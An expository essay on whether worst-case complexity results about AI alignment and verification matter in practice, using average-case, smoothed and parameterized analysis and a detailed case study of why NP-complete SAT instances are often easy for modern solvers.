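# Worst-case hardness results for AI alignment, read through average-case and parameterized complexity

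## What a hardness theorem says, and what it leaves open

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who rely on them intend. Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. Researchers have applied complexity theory to alignment, and much of what they have proved is discouraging. Under various formal definitions, it is intractable to learn what people want, to bring a human and an AI system into agreement, or to check that a finished system behaves as intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists several theorems about checking. For a common type of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which in practice means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. Verification is harder still for an idealised type of transformer, the architecture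 behind today's language models. For architectures powerful enough to run any computer program, no algorithm can decide whether such properties hold.

The paper accurately calls these "general worst-case results". A worst-case result concerns a problem's hardest inputs. The theorems do not establish whether anyone who builds or audits an AI system will encounter those inputs.

The theorems at issue concern three problems:

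- **Learning preferences.** The input is evidence about what a person values, such as past choices or answers to questions, and the question is which goals or preferences lie behind it.
- **Reaching agreement.** The input is a set of tasks together with the separate beliefs that humans and AI agents hold about them, and the question is how much they must tell each other before their estimates match closely.
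- **Verifying a system.** The input is a trained system and a specification of acceptable behaviour, and the question is whether the system meets the specification on every input it could receive.

### Problems, instances and the word "some"

In complexity theory, a *problem* is an infinite collection of possible inputs with the same question asked about each one. Verifying neural networks is a problem in this sense. An *instance* is one concrete input, such as a particular network together with one specification. In practice, people only ever have to solve particular instances.

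A method is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is too fast to qualify. The class P contains the yes/no problems that have an efficient method, and NP contains those whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check efficiently. The standard hard example is SAT, which asks whether some setting of the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true, and any such setting is a proof. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Almost all specialists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

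If P and NP differ, an NP-hardness theorem implies that every efficient method gives the wrong answer on at least one instance. Equivalently, Roughgarden (2020) writes in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* that any algorithm for an NP-hard problem errs on some inputs, takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, or both. The theorem does not establish how common those inputs are.

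Every method has bad instances, but no single instance is bad for every method. For any one network and specification, either a very short program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct. So it makes no sense to call one particular system NP-hard to verify. Roughgarden calls the view of the world implicit in worst-case analysis a "Murphy's Law" model, in which an adversary picks the input after seeing the algorithm.

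If a problem is hard in the worst case, every efficient method for solving it must fail on infinitely many instances, as Bogdanov and Trevisan point out in *Average-Case Complexity*. If a method failed on only finitely many, a programmer could repair it by storing the right answers in a table. But these instances can still be a vanishing share of the total.

### Why "no input causes harm" is a coNP claim

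A single harmful input refutes the claim that no input makes a given system cause harm, and anyone can check the refutation by running the system on that input. Problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable proofs like this form the class coNP, the counterpart of NP. A system that reads m bits has 2^m possible inputs, and no general way is known to give a short proof that all of them are harmless. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), a single-author preprint, uses the refutation argument to place perfect safety in coNP. It also gives a proof that the problem is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as anything in that class.

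"Does a harmful input exist?" is an NP question, and its opposite, "Is every input harmless?", is a coNP question. A method that answers one also answers the other. When one paper calls verification NP-complete and another calls it coNP-complete, the difference may be only in how the question is phrased.

Membership in coNP also requires that a refutation can be checked quickly, so the system must run quickly and an observer must be able to recognise harm in its output. Yao meets the second requirement by assuming a function that assigns every output a number, with zero meaning safe. An engineer could write that function for a specification such as "never overwrites a protected file", but nobody has one for "never manipulates the user", so the difficulty there arises before complexity theory can be applied.

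### A small reduction

Hardness proofs of this kind use a *reduction*, an efficient translation of one problem into another. Yao's reduction starts from TAUTOLOGY, the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under every setting of its variables.

The formula "a or not b" has two variables that are each 0 or 1, and it is false only when a = 0 and b = 1. A policy (a rule that maps inputs to outputs) can read two bits, evaluate the formula on them, and output "safe" if the result is true and "unsafe" if it is false. This policy has exactly one harmful input, (0, 1). A policy built the same way from "a or not a", which is always true, has none. In general, such a policy is perfectly safe if and only if its formula is a tautology, and building the policy takes little longer than copying out the formula. A fast and always correct safety verifier would therefore provide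 a fast test for tautologies, which cannot exist if P ≠ NP.

This proof constructs its hard instances by translating logical formulas into policies that contain them, without any training. It doesn't show what fraction of the policies people train resemble the constructed ones.

A problem can be NP-hard even when almost all of its instances are easy. Given any NP-hard problem, we can define a new one on strings of twice the length. If the first half of the string is all zeros, the answer is the old problem's answer for the second half; otherwise the answer is "no". The new problem is still NP-hard, because putting an equal number of zeros in front of an old instance reduces the old problem to the new one. Yet when each half is 100 bits long, fewer than one string in 10^30 starts with 100 zeros, and the rest are easy because their answer is always "no".

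The quantities in a reduction also need checking. Yao extends the theorem from perfect safety to small tolerated error rates, and argues that a tolerance of 10^-9, typical of high-stakes engineering, falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. The proof covers tolerances below 2^-m, where m is the number of variables, because a formula that fails in a single setting gives an error rate of 2^-m. With 29 variables or fewer, there are at most about 540 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. With 30 or more, 2^-m is below 10^-9, so the proof no longer covers that tolerance. About three billion random tests would then expose an error rate that high with 95% probability, provided the tests follow the distribution that defines the rate. The theorem about perfect safety still holds, but the extension supports a much weaker conclusion than the one Yao draws.

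### Limits that no computer can beat

An NP-hardness result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only under the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. Other lower bounds don't need this assumption because they concern how much information is required, rather than how much computation.

Suppose a learner wants to know how a person ranks ten options, and can only ask which of two options the person prefers. There are 3,628,800 possible rankings. Each question has two possible answers, so 21 questions can distinguish at most 2^21 rankings, or about 2.1 million. Any learner therefore needs at least 22 questions in the worst case. A minimum like this, which holds regardless of the learner's computing power, is called a *query lower bound*.

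A *communication lower bound* is the minimum number of bits that several parties must exchange to complete a task. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies agents who must agree, with high probability and to within a small margin, on a number of tasks. Even if the agents have unlimited computing power, the amount of communication is exponential when the number of task states grows exponentially with the input. A lower bound rules out any general improvement once there are exponentially many distinct tasks or agents.

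These bounds would still hold if P = NP, because they apply even to a learner with unlimited computing power, but they may not hold for the cases people meet in practice. If the learner already has a correct guess at the person's ranking, nine questions are enough to confirm it, one for each pair of neighbours in the list. Roughgarden makes a similar point about sorting: for many distributions over inputs, some algorithm needs fewer comparisons on average than the general bound.

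### Average-case and smoothed analysis

The gap between theorem and practice also appears in problems outside AI safety. Clustering data points is NP-hard under almost every natural definition, yet simple programs regularly find sensible clusters in real data. One explanation Roughgarden considers is that the hard instances may be those with no meaningful clusters, which nobody would want to cluster. Stating this explanation mathematically requires defining which instances matter in practice.

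Write C_A(x) for the cost of running algorithm A on instance x. Worst-case analysis takes the maximum of C_A(x) over all instances of size n. *Average-case analysis* replaces the maximum with an expectation:

average-case cost = E[C_A(x)], with x drawn from a stated distribution μ_n over instances of size n.

Bogdanov and Trevisan explain why specialists refine this formula. Suppose a method takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes 2^n. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the slow input adds only one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, the same input adds 2^n steps, so the average becomes exponential, even though squaring running times shouldn't change whether a method counts as efficient. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this problem by requiring longer runs to be correspondingly rarer. The probability of exceeding T steps must be at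 most a polynomial in n divided by T^c, for some constant c > 0.

The larger difficulty is that average-case claims depend on the distribution. Under one peculiar distribution, any NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case, so "easy on average" means little without a specified distribution. Roughgarden (2020), in *Distributional Analysis*, warns that an algorithm can also fit its assumed distribution so closely that it fails on any other. An NP-hardness theorem does not establish how hard a problem is on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan list as a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some NP problem is hard on average, which is the kind of hardness that cryptography needs.

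*Smoothed analysis* asks for less knowledge of where instances come from. An adversary chooses any instance at all, random noise then disturbs it slightly, and the analyst takes the expected cost for the adversary's best choice. The formula of Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, is

smoothed cost = max over x of size n of E[C_A(x + σ‖x‖g)],

where g is a vector of standard Gaussian noise, ‖x‖ measures the magnitude of the input and σ sets the relative size of the disturbance. As σ goes to zero the formula becomes worst-case analysis; when σ is so large that the noise swamps the input, it becomes a form of average-case analysis. In a later article, also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, the same researchers offer a picture. Plot running time against input, blur the plot a little, and read off the highest remaining peak.

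Spielman and Teng's test case was the simplex method for linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The method has worked very well since the 1940s, although Klee and Minty constructed programs in 1972 that force it to take exponential time. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of it has smoothed running time polynomial in the input size and 1/σ, so a slight error in the data is usually enough to avoid the bad programs. The argument needs numbers that noise can change slightly, and a logical formula has no low-order digits. Researchers have studied versions in which individual bits flip at random, but it is less obvious that real errors look like that.

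### Fixed-parameter tractability, with numbers

*Fixed-parameter tractability* involves no probability. It singles out a measurable feature of the instance, the parameter k, and asks whether k can absorb the whole explosion. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves every instance in

time f(k)·poly(n),

where f may grow very fast but depends on k alone, and poly(n) is a polynomial whose exponent does not change with k.

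Vertex cover is the textbook example. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some pairs of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Suppose the vertices are 10,000 measurements, and an edge joins any two that contradict each other. A cover of size 20 is then a set of 20 measurements whose removal leaves no contradiction. Deciding whether a graph has a cover of size k is NP-complete.

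*Towards Work-Efficient Parallel Parameterized Algorithms* (2019) describes a better way to find a vertex cover of size k than trying every set of k vertices. The algorithm picks any edge. At least one of the edge's two ends must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries each in turn. It puts that end in the cover, deletes it from the graph, and looks for a cover of size k − 1 in what remains. Each choice uses up one unit of k, so the search stops after k levels, with at most 2^k branches. At about n steps per branch, the total is about 2^k·n steps.

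With n = 10,000 and k = 20, that is about 10^10 steps, or ten seconds at a billion steps per second. The obvious approach, checking every set of 20 vertices, is usually estimated at n^k steps, which is 10^80. The exact number of sets is smaller, about 4 × 10^61, but checking them at the same speed would still take about 10^35 times the age of the universe. Both methods solve the same NP-complete problem and are always correct.

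Cleverer branching rules bring the exponential factor far below 2^k. The best known factor was 1.2738^k for more than a decade, until Harris and Narayanaswamy (2022) lowered it to 1.25284^k, ignoring polynomial factors, in *A faster algorithm for Vertex Cover parameterized by solution size*. The new factor is about 91 at k = 20, compared with about a million for 2^k, and about 6 × 10^9 at k = 100, compared with about 10^30. Still, under a standard strengthening of P ≠ NP, no algorithm can make the growth in k less than exponential, and when the smallest cover contains half the graph's vertices, the method's running time is exponential in the size of the graph.

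Some problems resist this treatment. Downey and Thilikos (2011), in *Confronting Intractability via Parameters*, compare vertex cover with dominating set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex is next to one of them. Both problems are NP-complete, so an NP-completeness theorem does not distinguish them. But the only algorithm the paper reports for dominating set essentially tries all the possibilities, in about n^k time. Theorists call such problems W[1]-hard, which means they probably have no FPT algorithm for the parameter in question.

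A reduction can also make a small parameter large. The vertices outside a vertex cover have no edges between them, so they form an independent set. A graph with n vertices therefore has a vertex cover of size k exactly when it has an independent set of size n − k. This reduction preserves NP-hardness, but in a graph with 10,000 vertices it turns a search for 20 vertices into a search for 9,980, and finding a *small* independent set is W[1]-hard. Readers of a proof that some alignment problem is NP-hard therefore also need to check which quantities its reduction made large.

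Downey and Thilikos are confident that real inputs always have structure beyond their size, and they think parameters are easier to apply in practice than average-case or smoothed analysis. Roughgarden is more guarded about what a parameterized analysis can explain. Besides proving that an algorithm is fast when the parameter k is small, one must show that k is small in the instances people care about, either by measuring it on representative examples or by modelling how those instances arise.

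## SAT solving: an NP-complete problem that is often easy in practice

Although SAT is NP-complete, engineers solve large instances of it every day. The input is a formula made of *clauses* joined by "and". Each clause is made of *literals* joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. A solution assigns true or false to each variable so that every clause has at least one true literal. A formula is *satisfiable* if it has a solution and *unsatisfiable* otherwise.

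Much of the demand for SAT solvers comes from people who check hardware and software. *Substructure in SAT* (Williams, 2013) describes how they turn the question "does some input produce this undesired behaviour?" into a formula that might have 1 million variables and 5 million clauses. Any solution gives an input that triggers the bug, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, the design does not have that bug.

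Szeider (2022) evaluates the proven running-time bound of PPSZ, a well-known SAT algorithm, for only 200 variables. The result is 1.364^200 steps, which would take about twice the age of the universe at one step per nanosecond. Yet at a 2009 workshop, Ed Clarke, a Turing Award winner who had spent some three decades on verification, and others said that their solvers easily handled every SAT instance that arose naturally (*SAT Solvers*, 2009, a post on Richard Lipton's blog). Competition results since then support a weaker version of this claim.

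### Clause learning on a small formula

Today's solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. A toy formula is enough to show every step. Suppose someone is choosing among five software packages, A to E, and each variable is 1 if the package goes in and 0 if it stays out. There are four clauses:

1. not A or not C or D (A and C together require D)
2. not C or not D or E (C and D together require E)
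3. not A or not D or not E (A, D and E cannot all be present)
4. B or C (at least one of B and C must be present)

The solver begins with a *decision*, or guess, that A = 1. This doesn't force the value of any other variable, because every clause can still come true in more than one way. So the solver guesses B = 1, and then C = 1.

After the third guess, clause 1 can be true only if D = 1, so the solver sets D to 1. Clause 2 then forces E = 1. Setting forced values in this way is called *unit propagation*, and it takes little computation. But now A, D and E are all 1, which makes clause 3 false, so the solver has reached a *conflict*.

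An older search method would undo the last guess and try C = 0. A CDCL solver first traces the conflict to its causes. Clause 3 rules out A, D and E all being 1. E was 1 only because C and D were (clause 2), so A, C and D cannot all be 1. D was 1 only because A and C were (clause 1), so A and C cannot both be 1. The solver adds this conclusion, "not A or not C", to the formula as a fifth clause, called the *learned clause*.

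The learned clause does not contain B, so the guess about B did not contribute to the conflict. The solver *backjumps* over that guess to the point where A = 1 was the only assignment. The new clause then forces C = 0, and clause 4 forces B = 1. After one more guess, D = 1, clause 3 forces E = 0, and every clause is true. The answer is to install A, B and D.

With five variables, the learned clause saves almost no work. But if the solver had guessed twenty unrelated variables between A and C, the older method could hit the same clash between A and C once for every setting of those variables, or about a million times. With the learned clause, the solver hits it only once.

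The tracing step is an instance of *resolution*, the rule that infers "w or u" from "v or w" and "not v or u". When a formula is unsatisfiable, a CDCL solver keeps learning clauses until it derives a contradiction, and the learned clauses, in order, amount to a resolution proof that no solution exists. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that CDCL's running time on an unsatisfiable formula is therefore at least the length of the shortest resolution proof, up to a polynomial factor, whichever rule it uses to choose its guesses.

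### What current solvers manage

The SAT Competition is a near-annual contest in which solvers run on the same formulas under the same time limit. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) covers 400 formulas, 62 of which had no known answer when the organisers listed them. The best sequential solver settled 327 (82%) within 5,000 seconds each, and the best parallel solver settled 337 (84%) within 1,000 seconds each.

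Results for 2026 come from SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group whose solver Mallob won the parallel track:

| Track | Time limit | Processor time per formula | Formulas solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main (sequential) | 5,000 s | 5,000 core-seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | 1,000 s | 32,000 core-seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | 200 s | 160,000 core-seconds | 301 |

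According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organisers planned for between 300 and 600 formulas, a range too wide to turn these counts into solve rates. The third column, the time limit multiplied by the number of cores, is more informative. If the tracks used the same formulas, a fivefold increase in processor time between the last two rows produced one extra solution. The comparison is rough, because parallel solvers waste some of their effort on coordination and 200 seconds is a short limit. Still, it is the pattern to expect if most formulas are easy and the rest are much too hard, with few in between.

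*(Un)Reasonable (In)Effectiveness* (Buss, 2018) describes solvers as almost routinely handling formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021) puts the figure for industrial formulas at tens of millions. A few formulas in the 2025 contest were so big that solvers ran out of memory while reading them.

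These numbers don't measure the share of everyday formulas that solvers can handle. Codel and colleagues list "new challenging benchmarks" among the competition's goals, so the organisers have reason to leave out formulas that every solver finishes immediately. An engineer's success rate may well be higher than 82%, though it may be lower in a field whose formulas nobody has submitted to the competition.

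### Explanations for the easy formulas

Specialists broadly agree that industrial formulas contain some hidden structure and that solvers exploit it without being explicitly programmed to, but they disagree about what the structure is. Szeider distinguishes parameters that provably make a certain algorithm fast when they are small from parameters that only correlate with solvers' running time. A full explanation would need a parameter that has both properties and is also small in real formulas. Li and colleagues conclude that no earlier proposal meets all these requirements for a large share of industrial instances.

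Williams, Gomes and Selman introduced **formula backdoors** in 2003. A *strong backdoor* is a set of variables for which every setting lets unit propagation alone settle the rest of the formula. With a known strong backdoor of k variables, a solver can try all 2^k settings and run a fast unit-propagation check on each, so its running time provably has the FPT form f(k)·poly(n). If a formula has a million variables and a known strong backdoor of twenty, the solver needs at most about a million of these checks. A *weak backdoor* is a set of variables with at least one setting from which unit propagation reaches a solution, so unsatisfiable formulas have none.

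*Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which many satisfiable industrial formulas had weak backdoors of around 1% of the variables, against roughly 50% for random formulas. But 1% of a million variables is 10,000, and a bound of 2^10,000 is too large to be useful. Zulkoski and colleagues judged it infeasible to compute even a non-trivial upper bound on the size of strong backdoors, the kind that would matter for proving a formula unsatisfiable.

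Another theorem shows that SAT is fixed-parameter tractable in **treewidth**. Treewidth measures how far a formula's graph is from being a tree, where the graph has one vertex per variable and an edge between any two variables that share a clause. When treewidth is small, an algorithm can cut the graph into pieces at a few variables, solve the pieces separately for each setting of those variables, and combine the results. CDCL solvers do not work this way, however, and Mull and colleagues object that a different algorithm's ability to exploit small treewidth cannot explain CDCL's success. Treewidth is not reliably small, either. On the application formulas that Zulkoski and colleagues measured, their upper bound on treewidth averaged about a third of the number of variables, and other researchers have found easy industrial formulas with large treewidth.

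**Community structure** belongs to the second group. It uses the same graph and asks whether the variables fall into clusters with many edges inside and few between. The usual score is *modularity*:

Q = max over partitions of Σ_C [ (share of edges inside C) − (share of edge-ends in C)² ],

where C runs over the clusters and the squared term is the share of edges one would expect inside C if the edges fell at random. Ten equal clusters with no edges between them score 10 × (1/10 − 1/100) = 0.9. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) documents high modularity in industrial formulas and very low modularity in random ones. In the data of Zulkoski and colleagues the averages are 0.75 for application formulas and 0.14 for random formulas.

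Predicting how long a solver will take is a harder test than separating industrial from random formulas. Zulkoski and colleagues assembled about 7,000 formulas and tried to predict the logarithm of the running time of MapleCOMSPS, the solver that won the main track in 2016. The figures below are adjusted R² values, roughly the share of the variation in running time that a model accounts for. Application formulas come from practical uses such as verification, crafted ones mostly encode mathematical puzzles, and the Agile set comes from a single program-testing tool.

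| What the model uses | Application | Crafted | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Size and treewidth | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Size and weak backdoors | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Size, communities and modularity | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| Size and backdoors adapted to clause learning | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Size and backbone (the variables that have the same value in every solution) | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
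| Best mixture of parameters for that column | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The application column matters most here, and no single theory accounts for even a fifth of the variation in it. The figures in the Agile column are high, but size alone accounts for 84% of the variation there, so the structural parameters have little left to explain. The rows are not strictly comparable, because many parameters take longer to compute than the formula takes to solve, and the researchers got values for only some formulas. The best application model, for example, covers 420 of 1,238 formulas.

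Li and colleagues did better with **hierarchical community structure**. They split the graph into communities and keep splitting each community until none splits further. They describe the resulting tree with features such as the size of the smallest communities and the number of edges between communities at each level. Their motivation is that people design circuits and programs as modules within modules, and the formulas may inherit this structure. A model using these features reached an R² of 0.83 on 1,880 formulas of five kinds.

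That is far above 0.29, but some of the gap comes from the set-up. Li and colleagues pooled the five kinds of formula in equal numbers, so a model could improve its score just by recognising a formula's kind, which their classifier could do with 99% accuracy. They also left out every formula that the solver failed to finish in 5,000 seconds. The score was a still impressive 0.74 within verification formulas alone, and 0.48 within cryptographic formulas.

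Their controlled experiment is stronger evidence because it used artificial formulas and changed one feature at a time. Solving time rose from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000 when the smallest communities grew from 15 variables to 20, and from 0.03 seconds to more than 5,000 when the depth increased from four levels to five.

Li and colleagues proved that sufficiently good values of these features exclude large *expanders*, which are subgraphs so well connected that no small cut separates them. The known proofs of hardness for resolution depend on expanders. But Li and colleagues could not prove that formulas with good values are easy. They also constructed formulas that have good values on several of the features but whose shortest resolution proofs grow faster than any polynomial in the formula's size.

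So engineers had fast solvers for about a quarter of a century before anyone had even a good statistical account of why they are fast, and there is still no proof. SAT's history therefore suggests that, for a hardness theorem about alignment, having no explanation for why the relevant instances would be easy is only weak evidence that they are hard, and having a plausible story about their structure is only weak evidence that they are easy. People found out whether real SAT formulas were easy by collecting thousands of them and running solvers on them, and plausible parameters such as treewidth then turned out to predict very little.

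### Formulas that stay hard

The same solvers struggle with random formulas far smaller than industrial ones. In a random 3-SAT formula, each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, each negated with probability one half. Large random formulas almost always have a solution below about 4.27 clauses per variable and almost never have one above it. The hardest formulas cluster around this threshold, as Cheeseman and co-workers reported in 1991.

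A short calculation shows why a boundary exists. A three-variable clause fails for one setting in eight, so on average 2^n·(7/8)^m settings satisfy all m clauses. This average falls below one when m/n passes ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, after which almost every large formula is unsatisfiable. The true boundary is lower, near 4.27, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up. Well below the boundary, there are so many solutions that a solver can easily find one. Far above it, a solver reaches contradictions after comparatively few guesses. Near the boundary, solutions are scarcer than they are well below it, and contradictions take more guesses to reach than they do far above it.

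Outside this random model, the ratio doesn't reliably predict how hard a formula is. Li and colleagues point out that easy and hard formulas can be generated with the same ratio. The random formulas themselves can be very hard, however. Zulkoski and colleagues wanted some as a baseline, but found those from recent competitions too difficult for CDCL solvers and used formulas from 2007 and 2009 instead.

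Chvátal and Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, over a range of ratios, almost all unsatisfiable random formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. A CDCL run on an unsatisfiable formula contains a resolution proof, so CDCL takes exponential time on almost all of these formulas. Unlike an NP-hardness theorem, this result concerns typical instances and does not assume P ≠ NP, but it covers only methods that amount to resolution.

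The pigeonhole principle shows how much that limitation can matter. Eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. A SAT formula stating that they can has 110 variables, one for each pigeon-hole pair, and 561 clauses, of which 11 give every pigeon a hole and 550 stop any two from sharing. Counting the pigeons and holes is enough to show that the formula has no solution. But resolution has no quick way to count, and Haken proved in 1985, as Buss recounts, that the length of resolution proofs of the principle must grow exponentially with the number of holes.

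A solver can get around this by using methods other than resolution. Because the pigeons are interchangeable, it can add clauses that keep only one arrangement from each set of equivalent ones. Resolution could never derive these clauses, because they remove solutions when there are any, although they always leave at least one. This technique is called *symmetry breaking*. SAtRes lists the solver Kissat, combined with the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma, as the winner of the 2026 main track. Engineers can thus use a lower bound for one method to work out what to add to it.

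No known trick makes formulas that encode cryptography easy to solve. Buss gives two examples, a formula whose solution would reveal the factors of a large number and one whose solution would invert a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which cryptographers believe is hard to reverse. Whoever creates such a formula can start with the solution and build the formula from it, while everyone else has to search for the solution. Nobody has proved that these formulas are hard to solve, but much commerce relies on the conjecture that they are.

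These formulas are hard to reconcile with any theory that structure makes SAT easy, because a hash function is designed and built from repeated parts, much like the circuits that verification engineers check. Li and colleagues included formulas that encode the search for inputs to the standard hash functions SHA-1 and SHA-256, and their model predicted running times least accurately for cryptographic formulas. They call these an outlier and say that neither their experiments nor earlier ones explain why they are hard for CDCL.

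Mull, Fremont and Seshia proved two theorems about community structure. The first shows that SAT remains NP-hard even if every input has excellent community structure. They start with any hard formula, add a new variable x, and add every clause of the form "x or y or z", where y and z are old variables. Setting x = 1 satisfies all the new clauses, so the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original is, but now every variable shares a clause with every other. They then combine ten copies of this formula, each with different variable names. Each copy is a perfect cluster with no links to the rest, so the modularity is at least 0.9, and solving the whole is as hard as solving the original.

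The first theorem's formulas are arguably unrealistic, so the second theorem concerns typical formulas from a model that other researchers had proposed as a stand-in for industrial ones. The model divides the variables into c equal communities and draws each clause at random, from inside one community with probability p and across several otherwise. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c. Mull and colleagues proved that if c grows more slowly than n^(1/10), CDCL takes exponential time on almost all unsatisfiable formulas from the model.

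The condition on c is restrictive because n^(1/10), ignoring constant factors, is only about four when n is a million. Mull and colleagues note that the theorem must fail when communities are very small and numerous, since one of them will probably be unsatisfiable by itself and yield a short proof of unsatisfiability. They also concede that good structure might slow exponential growth enough to make real formulas manageable, even if the growth remains exponential.

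Their experiments suggest that something like this happens. When communities had about 270 variables, the solver took only about three times as long on formulas with 165,000 variables as on formulas with 3,000. Running time rose exponentially with community size and depended much less on formula size. Similarly, Li and colleagues later found that adding five variables to each community can make a formula take a thousand times longer to solve. Both results suggest that community size is a better candidate for the parameter k than modularity, at least for artificial formulas.

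### Finding a solution and ruling one out

With lucky guesses, a solver can find a solution to a satisfiable formula without hitting a conflict. But on an unsatisfiable formula, even a CDCL solver that makes the best possible guess at every step has to produce a resolution proof, and for random formulas and pigeonhole formulas the shortest such proof is exponentially long.

An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no solution to check, so the competition requires sequential solvers to output a proof, which a separate program then checks. In 2025 the checkers had 45,000 seconds per formula, nine times as long as the solvers, and a formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. SAtRes also entered a version of its parallel solver that checked its reasoning as it ran. The group reports that this version performed significantly worse than the unchecked one but gave extremely high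 confidence in its answers.

Scores show a modest gap between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The best sequential results in 2025 were 173 satisfiable formulas solved and 161 unsatisfiable ones. The best average times, including a penalty for unsolved formulas, were 716 seconds and 2,327 seconds respectively. In the parallel track the counts were closer, at 172 and 168. The satisfiable and unsatisfiable sets contain different formulas, so these comparisons are not controlled. Proving that no solution exists is clearly feasible for many formulas that people care about, and finding a solution is not always easier, as the cryptographic formulas show.

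When solutions to a formula represent harmful inputs, proving that no harmful input exists means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. Most testing of AI systems tries to find failures, and success at that therefore gives little indication of how hard it would be to prove that none remain. If a solver reaches its time limit while checking such a claim, the engineer has neither a counterexample nor a guarantee. Verifiers for neural networks, many of which use a similar search, can also time out without an answer.

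## Fixed-parameter tractability and inferring goals from behaviour

A parameterized analysis usually starts with the choice of a parameter k. The analyst then tries to prove either that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for k or that it is W[1]-hard. SAT engineers worked in the opposite order, building fast solvers first and then looking for a parameter to explain their speed. Cognitive scientists have applied parameterized analysis to a problem that alignment researchers also face, inferring what people want from what they do.

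### How the proofs work

Besides a branching search like the one for vertex cover, another way to prove tractability is to shrink the instance first. In that example, the goal is to remove 20 of 10,000 measurements so that no contradictions remain. Any measurement that contradicts more than 20 others has to go, because keeping it would mean removing all of those others. After that, each remaining measurement contradicts at most 20 others, so 20 removals can settle at most 400 contradictions. If more than 400 are left, the answer is no. Otherwise the exponential search handles at most 400 contradictions, however many measurements there were at the start. *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2013) points out that any problem a computer can solve at all is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a polynomial-time procedure can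 shrink every instance to a size that depends only on k.

Proofs of W[1]-hardness need a stricter kind of reduction than proofs of NP-hardness. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) lists three conditions. The new instance must have the same answer as the old one, the reduction must take at most f(k)·poly(n) time, and the new parameter must be bounded by a function of the old parameter alone. The reduction from vertex cover to independent set breaks the last condition because it changes the parameter from k to n − k, so in a graph with 10,000 vertices, k = 20 becomes 9,980.

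One of their own reductions is from *hitting set* to *planning*. Planning is the problem of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A state is a setting of some variables, and each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. The parameter k is the maximum length of the plan. An example of hitting set is deciding whether k people can be chosen so that every team on a list includes at least one of them. The reduction creates a lamp for each team, initially off, and an action for each person that turns on the lamps of all that person's teams. A plan of at most k actions can light every lamp exactly when k people are enough to cover every team.

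The reduction leaves k unchanged, and hitting set is complete for W[2], a class that theorists believe contains harder problems than W[1]. Planning is therefore W[2]-hard when the parameter is the length of the plan, so knowing that a short plan exists probably doesn't make it easy to find.

Researchers use the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH) to determine how fast f must grow for a fixed-parameter tractable problem. ETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can solve SAT with three literals per clause in time 2^o(n), where n is the number of variables and o(n) is any quantity that becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. It is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow a running time of 2^√n.

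The exponential lower bound for vertex cover assumes ETH. A textbook reduction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a graph that has a cover of size k = n + 2m exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Another standard result lets us assume that m is at most a fixed multiple of n, so k is proportional to n. An algorithm that solved vertex cover in 2^o(k)·poly(n) steps would then solve SAT in 2^o(n) steps and refute ETH.

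### A precedent in checking systems

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for describing how a system behaves over time. An LTL formula can express requirements such as "every request eventually gets a reply" or "two trains are never in the tunnel together". *LTL model checking* is the problem of deciding whether every possible run of a system with finitely many states satisfies a given LTL formula. It is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes all of NP and coNP, so LTL model checking is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

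Lichtenstein and Pnueli (1985) nevertheless showed that the cost is exponential only in the length of the formula and grows linearly with the system:

time = |M|·2^O(|φ|),

where |M| counts the system's states and transitions and |φ| is the length of the formula. One way to reach this bound is to translate the negated formula into a small machine that recognises violations. The machine may have exponentially many states, but only in |φ|. Pairing every state of the system with every state of the machine produces a graph, and some run violates the formula exactly when this graph contains a certain kind of reachable loop. Finding such a loop takes linear time.

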